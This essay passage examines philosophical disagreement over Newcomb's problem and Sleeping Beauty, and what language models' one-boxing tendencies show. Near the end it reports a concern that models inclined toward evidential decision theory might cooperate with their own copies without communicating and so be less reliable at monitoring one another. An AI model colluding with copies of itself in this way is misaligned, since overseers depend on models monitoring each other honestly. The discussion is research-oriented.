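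Few philosophers share Dietrich's pessimism. PhilPeople lists 1,775 answers to the 2020 survey's question about whether there is any philosophical progress. Only 3.8 per cent were "none", while 46.6 per cent were "a little" and 41.7 per cent were "a lot". The question did not define progress, so those who answered "a lot" may have had better theories in mind rather than agreement. Philosophers also have an interest in believing that their subject advances.

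### The Monty Hall problem

Some puzzles that divide experts get settled. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door to reveal a goat. The player may then keep the first door or switch to the remaining one.

In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote in *Parade* magazine that the player should switch. Thousands of readers, including many with doctorates, told her she was wrong, but she was right. In 300 games, the player's first pick is the car about 100 times. In the other 200 or so, the host has to open the only other door with a goat, which leaves the car behind the remaining door. Switching therefore wins two-thirds of the time.

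The answer depends on the host's rule. If the host opens one of the other two doors at random, he reveals the car in about 100 of the 300 games. In the other 200 or so, the first pick is right about 100 times, so switching wins only half the time. Stating the rule removes this source of confusion, just as stating the predictor's accuracy about each kind of player does in Newcomb's problem. But many people who understood the rule still got the probability wrong. They could check it by playing the game with three cards. The mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly accepted the answer only after a colleague showed him a computer simulation.

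Newcomb's problem would be just as easy to simulate, but the simulation would only give the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, which both sides already accept. A programmer could also replay each game with the opposite choice, but the program would need a rule for what the opaque box contains in the replay. If the contents stay the same, every one-boxer gains $1,000 by switching to two boxes. If the predictor makes a new forecast to match the new choice, most one-boxers lose the million by switching. The programmer has to pick one of these rules before running the program, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which to pick.

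### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem is more like Newcomb's. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the procedure. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

In 2000, Elga argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of one-third. He reasoned that if she learned it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally likely, so "heads and Monday" is as likely as "tails and Monday". If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so "tails and Monday" is as likely as "tails and Tuesday". The three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and only one includes heads.

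Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is one-half, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up and has learned nothing new about the coin. He had to reject Elga's first step. If heads has a probability of one-half and each tails waking has one-quarter, then learning that it is Monday should raise her confidence in heads to

½ / (½ + ¼) = ⅔

A simulation cannot settle this either. In 1,000 runs, the coin lands heads in about 500, or half. But there are about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so only about a third of the wakings follow heads. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which fraction should determine Beauty's confidence that the coin landed heads.

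In the 2020 survey, philosophers agreed even less about the Sleeping Beauty problem than about Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople reports that of the 429 who answered, 27.7 per cent chose one-third and 18.7 per cent chose one-half. The other 53.6 per cent were undecided or gave some other reply, compared with 30.8 per cent for Newcomb's problem. A further 702 skipped the question or did not know the puzzle well enough to answer.

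One might hope to settle Beauty's question by finding out which answer leads to better bets. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and she is sure that she would make the same choice at both wakings. If the coin landed tails, she loses the price of two tickets. A follower of EDT counts both losses, because buying now is evidence that she also buys at the other waking. A follower of CDT counts only the ticket she is buying now. If c is the price, a follower of EDT who thinks heads has a probability of one-half should buy when

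½ × (1 − c) − ½ × 2c > 0

which simplifies to c < ⅓. The other prices follow in the same way:

| Probability of heads | Theory of choice | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | CDT | 50 cents |
| One-half | EDT | 33 cents |
| One-third | CDT | 33 cents |
| One-third | EDT | 20 cents |

Over many runs, someone who always buys the bet breaks even at 33 cents. Two of the four combinations of a probability for the coin and a theory of choice give this price, and they differ in both the probability and the theory. We can therefore use Beauty's bets to tell which probability is right only if we have already chosen between EDT and CDT.

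## What each explanation predicts about much smarter reasoners

Philosophers have limited time, make mistakes and have careers to think about. Any of these might keep the dispute about Newcomb's problem going, so we can compare the explanations by asking whether reasoners without these limits would still disagree. We will call a reasoner ideal if it knows every argument about the problem, including those not yet published, makes no mistakes in following them, and has nothing to gain or lose by defending an answer.

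This definition doesn't require good judgement, because reasoners who gave every argument the weight it deserves would agree by definition whenever the problem had a correct answer. Two ideal reasoners may therefore start from different premises, as long as each is consistent.

We should also ask much smarter reasoners for advice instead of asking them to play. An ideal player might know itself well enough for the tickle defence to apply, or might suspect that it was the predictor's simulation. EDT and CDT agree in both cases, but only because the player no longer faces the usual problem. It is more useful to ask an ideal reasoner how many boxes a person should take if they have ordinary self-knowledge and are certain they aren't a simulation.

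### A prediction for each explanation

| Source of the dispute | What ideal reasoners would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An unclear problem | Agree about each exact version, perhaps with different answers for different versions | They still disagree about one fully specified version |
| Different views of control | Agree only if argument can change those views | They share a view of control but disagree about the boxes |
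| Judging acts or dispositions | Agree on the best act and the best disposition, but perhaps not on which to follow | They disagree about which act is best |
| The word "rational" | Stop arguing, but perhaps still choose differently | Each still thinks the other gives bad advice |
| Training, selection and incentives | Lose the specialists' lean towards two boxes | The lean is just as strong without these causes |
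| No correct answer | Go on disagreeing, agree that there is no answer, or agree on a choice for a reason other than the arguments | Independent reasoners start on both sides, and arguments bring them to the same choice |

If the problem is merely unclear, ideal reasoners would notice every missing detail and ask about it. They might then all recommend two boxes against a predictor who goes by birthplace and one box against a predictor who runs simulations. But Joyce and Ahmed already disagree about nearly the same precise description, which counts against this explanation.

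The explanation from control makes a much weaker prediction. Some causal theorists may hold the past fixed because of a mistake about counterfactuals, which an ideal reasoner would correct. Others may hold it fixed as a basic premise, which argument might not change. The explanation is compatible with both agreement and disagreement, so individuals provide a better test. Those who change their view of what the player controls should change their advice about the boxes at the same time, as Spohn did.

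Removing career incentives and one-sided teaching would remove a bias, but it would not show which answer is right. If the arguments are as evenly balanced as the undergraduates in 2009 seemed to find them, ideal reasoners might divide evenly. The incentives explanation therefore predicts full agreement only if the arguments strongly favour one side and something has kept specialists from seeing this.

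If Newcomb's problem has no correct answer, what we should expect from ideal reasoners depends on why it has none. If the standard of rationality is indeterminate, they should recognise this and agree that neither answer is correct. If rationality makes two conflicting demands, they should agree that the player goes wrong either way. Lasting disagreement fits best with the broader claim that there are no facts about what anyone should choose, since each reasoner could then keep its own attitude without making a mistake.

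But lasting disagreement would not prove that claim. Someone might expect the sun not to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. Past failures would not change their mind, because by their reasoning a rule that has always failed is due to succeed. They could stay consistent forever and still be wrong about the sun. Similarly, one of two ideal reasoners could hold a false premise about choice that no argument can correct.

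### Whether a reasoner could think its way out of CDT

Some researchers doubt that greater intelligence would change causal theorists' minds. In *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen argue that CDT is self-consistent, so a reasoner inclined towards it can get stuck there.

Suppose a reasoner follows CDT until 1 January, when it can rewrite its own decision rule. Some predictors will examine it in February. As with Parfit's pill, CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer in their games, because the rewrite will affect their forecasts. Another predictor examined the reasoner in December and has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. The rewrite cannot affect that forecast, and one-boxing would lose $1,000, so the new rule still recommends taking both boxes in that game. A reasoner that starts with EDT treats its rewrite as evidence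 about the December forecast as well as the February ones.

| When the predictor examined the reasoner | New rule of a reasoner who began with CDT | New rule of a reasoner who began with EDT |
|---|---|---|
| December, before the rewriting | Two boxes | One box |
| February, after the rewriting | One box | One box |

The rule in the middle column is nicknamed "son of CDT". The two reasoners now agree about every game in which the prediction has not yet been made, and disagree about games like the original one, in which the predictor has finished before the player hears of the game. Neither has any reason, by its own standard, to rewrite itself again. The Manifund proposal adds that followers of other theories would also want their future selves to keep following those theories.

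This shows that an ideal reasoner could remain a causal theorist, but not that it would. A reasoner that changes its decision rule for gain picks the rule that does best by its present standard. Nozick and Spohn changed their views by questioning the standard itself, not by following CDT's recommendation. Whether ideal reasoners would converge depends on whether arguments about the standard can persuade all of them, and CDT's self-consistency does not settle that.

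### How much agreement would prove

If ideal reasoners did agree, their agreement would be good evidence only if they had reached it separately. Suppose that one-boxing and two-boxing start out equally likely to be correct, and that each reasoner has a 70 per cent chance of finding the correct answer. If ten independent reasoners all recommend one box, the odds in favour of one-boxing are

(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

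If the ten are copies of a single reasoner, they provide only one opinion, and the odds are 7 to 3. Now suppose that they are probably independent, but that there is a one in ten chance that they all took their answer from the same source, which is itself 70 per cent reliable. The odds are then

(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 3.2 to 1

If we suspect even slightly that the reasoners' answers have a common source, their agreement loses nearly all its force as evidence. Ten independent reasoners of this quality would all be right only about 3 per cent of the time, so if all ten agree, a common source is a likely explanation.

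Ideal reasoners would be more reliable than this in most subjects, but they might not be on Newcomb's problem. They make no errors in reasoning, so they can be wrong only if they start from a false premise, and a common origin could give them all the same one.

The reasoners' agreement would be good evidence for their answer only if they had learned from different material, had not seen one another's conclusions, and had not been rewarded by their makers for either answer. The evidence would be stronger if some had started as one-boxers and others as two-boxers, because a shared starting point could not then explain their agreement.

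Independence is hard to measure from answers alone. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two AI models are by how often they give the same answer to multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Two models that answered at random would match about 34 per cent of the time. But some of the questions have correct answers, and two models that each get 98 per cent of those right must agree on at least 96 per cent of them, however different their origins. Shared mistakes would be more informative, because two models that often choose the same wrong answer when several are available probably learned it from the same place.

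### Tests of language models

Anyone can question a language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of human writing, even though nobody can consult an ideal reasoner. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for such models that separates skill from attitude. A skill question, such as what CDT would recommend in a certain case, has a correct answer. An attitude question asks what somebody in that case should do.

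According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, the current version has 407 questions of skill and 130 of attitude. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second specialist checked every answer. A model that guessed at random would get 40 per cent of the skill questions right. One attitude question is whether two exact copies of an agent should cooperate when they play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. One skill question is whether a player about to face transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask, which serves the same purpose as the evidential theorist's blindfold.

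The main finding of 2024 was that more skilled models also agreed more often with EDT. The blog post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* adds that one-boxing also correlated with higher scores on general tests of ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 repeated the test on recent Claude models and found the same pattern. When Anthropic let a model compute more before answering, both its skill and its agreement with EDT rose.

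EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions, so this does not mean that the models are evidential theorists. Anthropic examined 102 written records of Mythos 5 working out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it followed FDT in ten. FDT fits these choices best, because a causal theorist would have chosen differently in the 90 cases and an evidential theorist would have chosen differently in the ten. However, Anthropic relied on the model's own view of what FDT recommends and did not have specialists check it.

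An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits FDT less neatly. The discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong review, includes a breakdown of 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so a hidden preference for FDT cannot explain those disagreements. FDT clearly recommends a different answer on only two.

The breakdown leaves out 16 further questions because they also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's method will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal theorist than an evidential one, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. The scoring counts "no" as the causal answer, but someone could answer "no" just because they think an assistant has no such duty.

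Others have put the original problem to models directly. In 2025, jacktlab reported in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* that o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes a similar test from early 2026, in which DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 all took one box and answered one-third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Those two answers are hard to combine, because a follower of EDT who answers one-third prices Beauty's ticket too low.

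The writer then asked whether the models would change their answer if the million were only $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, the expected values are

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

With these sums, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok reached almost the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which the writer regards as more principled. It is hard to see what the principle could be, since EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend two boxes when the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. Claude also stayed with one box, but it seems to have assumed that the predictor is never wrong, in which case one-boxing pays a dollar more.

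In the smoking lesion problem, every model that answered said it would smoke. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but EDT also recommends both to someone who accepts the tickle defence. The test was informal, with a few prompts to each model and no repeated trials. The writer warns that asking for a "personal" answer may have influenced the results.

### What the models learned from us

The models agree with one another far more than philosophers do, and they mostly choose the answer that specialists reject. One commenter on LessWrong was unsurprised and took this to show that language models are more sensible than many philosophers. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* lists several possible explanations, including that the models have "converged on something True" and that they were influenced by human writing or by the people whose ratings help train them.

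The most obvious explanation for the models' one-boxing is the human writing they were trained on, especially the many LessWrong posts in favour of one box. In the site's discussion of *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, one reader pointed out that some models call the predictor "Omega", a name that is common on that site but rare among academic philosophers. The models were probably trained on Lewis and Joyce too, but more plentiful text has more influence on a model, and forum posts may outnumber journal articles.

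A transcript in the *System Card* shows how a model can recognize a problem instead of reasoning through it. Mythos 5 was asked to advise someone who had received a letter demanding $100 million. A perfect predictor sends the letter in two situations: when there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or when there is a scandal, costing $150 million, and the recipient will refuse. Paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends it, but paying doesn't prevent a scandal, so CDT and FDT recommend refusing. Mythos 5 worked through the theories and chose to refuse. It then recognized the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled which answer they defend, and wrote "The expected answer: No." The transcript therefore doesn't show how it would have answered a case it had never seen.

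The link between skill and one-boxing is also ambiguous. More capable models may be better at recognising that the arguments favour one box. But they may also be better at recalling what people have written about the problem online, or at guessing which answer the questioner expects. Extra computing could help with any of these.

Training can push models in the other direction as well. Suppose that a company makes 16 copies of a model play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If 12 copies cooperate and four defect, the average scores are

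Cooperate: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.47

Defect: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

If the company then strengthens whatever reasoning led to above-average scores, the model will learn to defect, even though all 16 copies would do better if they all cooperated. The Manifund proposal says that most training in which several agents interact leads models to behave like causal theorists. Such training has made at least one model, Kimi K2.6, more sympathetic to CDT even in abstract discussion.

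So although a language model has no career, it has something like incentives, because training rewards some answers and not others. The models' agreement therefore cannot show what would happen to the dispute without incentives. Their answers are also not independent, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and rival companies train their models on much of the same text.

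Another reason for one-boxing would apply to a language model but not to most people. A reader of *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggested that the models take one box because they know that somebody can predict them by running the same program. On Neal's reasoning about simulations, even a causal theorist in that position might take one box. Researchers could ask each model what a human player should do, to separate this reason from the model's view of the problem itself. They could also train a model only on text from before 1969 and then describe the boxes to it. Such a model would still have learned ordinary human ideas about causes and choices, but not anyone's answer to the problem.

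Current models also fall short of an ideal reasoner at judging arguments, the skill that matters most here. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the decision-theory skill questions correctly. They also asked models to rate arguments on philosophical and similar topics, and compared the ratings with those of human researchers. Even the best models scored well below the highest score that Cooper and colleagues think possible on that test. Lewis and Ahmed both knew what each theory recommends and still disagreed, so to settle the dispute a reasoner would have to judge which of their premises to accept.

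### Leaving the question to later reasoners

If smarter reasoners are coming, people could wait for them to settle Newcomb's problem. Waiting would do little harm in most human decisions, since EDT and CDT agree about nearly all of them. But AI systems may more often face decisions on which the theories disagree, because they can meet exact copies of themselves. Anthropic tests its models' decision theory for this reason. It suggests that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which could be useful but could also make them less reliable at monitoring one another.

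Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen argue in the Manifund proposal that the question is urgent. A system that starts with CDT may keep it and pass it on to its successors. Most people know little about decision theory and find it easier to ask a language model than a specialist, so the opinions of early systems could also shape what people think for a long time. Later models would then learn from what those people write, and a view that arose by accident in training could come to look like a consensus.

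They acknowledge that their argument applies to any theory, but they worry most about CDT. They want to reduce what they call spurious tendencies towards it, partly by adding examples of the reasoning they favour to models' training data. They say they want later reflection to be careful and open. But if a developer trains a model away from CDT, the model's later rejection of CDT is no longer evidence against the theory. The same problem would arise if a causal theorist trained a model towards CDT.

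The computer engineer Wei Dai is doubtful for a more general reason. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, Dai (2019) considers several ways humanity could deal with unsolved philosophical problems, such as slowing down technology until people have solved them, or working out how philosophical problems ought to be solved and building that method into an AI. He finds drawbacks in every option. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that some problems about values seem to need a breakthrough of the second kind, convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

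For Newcomb's problem, that would mean agreeing on a method before agreeing on an answer. One-boxers and two-boxers are not close to this, since they disagree even about which players' winnings to compare. A method could also convince everyone without being correct, particularly if its author were extremely persuasive. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a 2026 interview with Dai, discusses the danger of AI systems that are too good at persuasion, and whether a good future requires philosophers to converge at all or only requires well-designed institutions.

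How sensible it is to wait for smarter reasoners depends on why the experts disagree. If the problem is unclear, or if careers and one-sided teaching have distorted the debate, smarter reasoners should be able to help, and people could check their explanations. If the dispute comes from basic premises about choice, a smarter reasoner may only repeat the premises its makers gave it. To learn anything from its answer, people would have to keep some systems free of training on this question and record each system's initial view.
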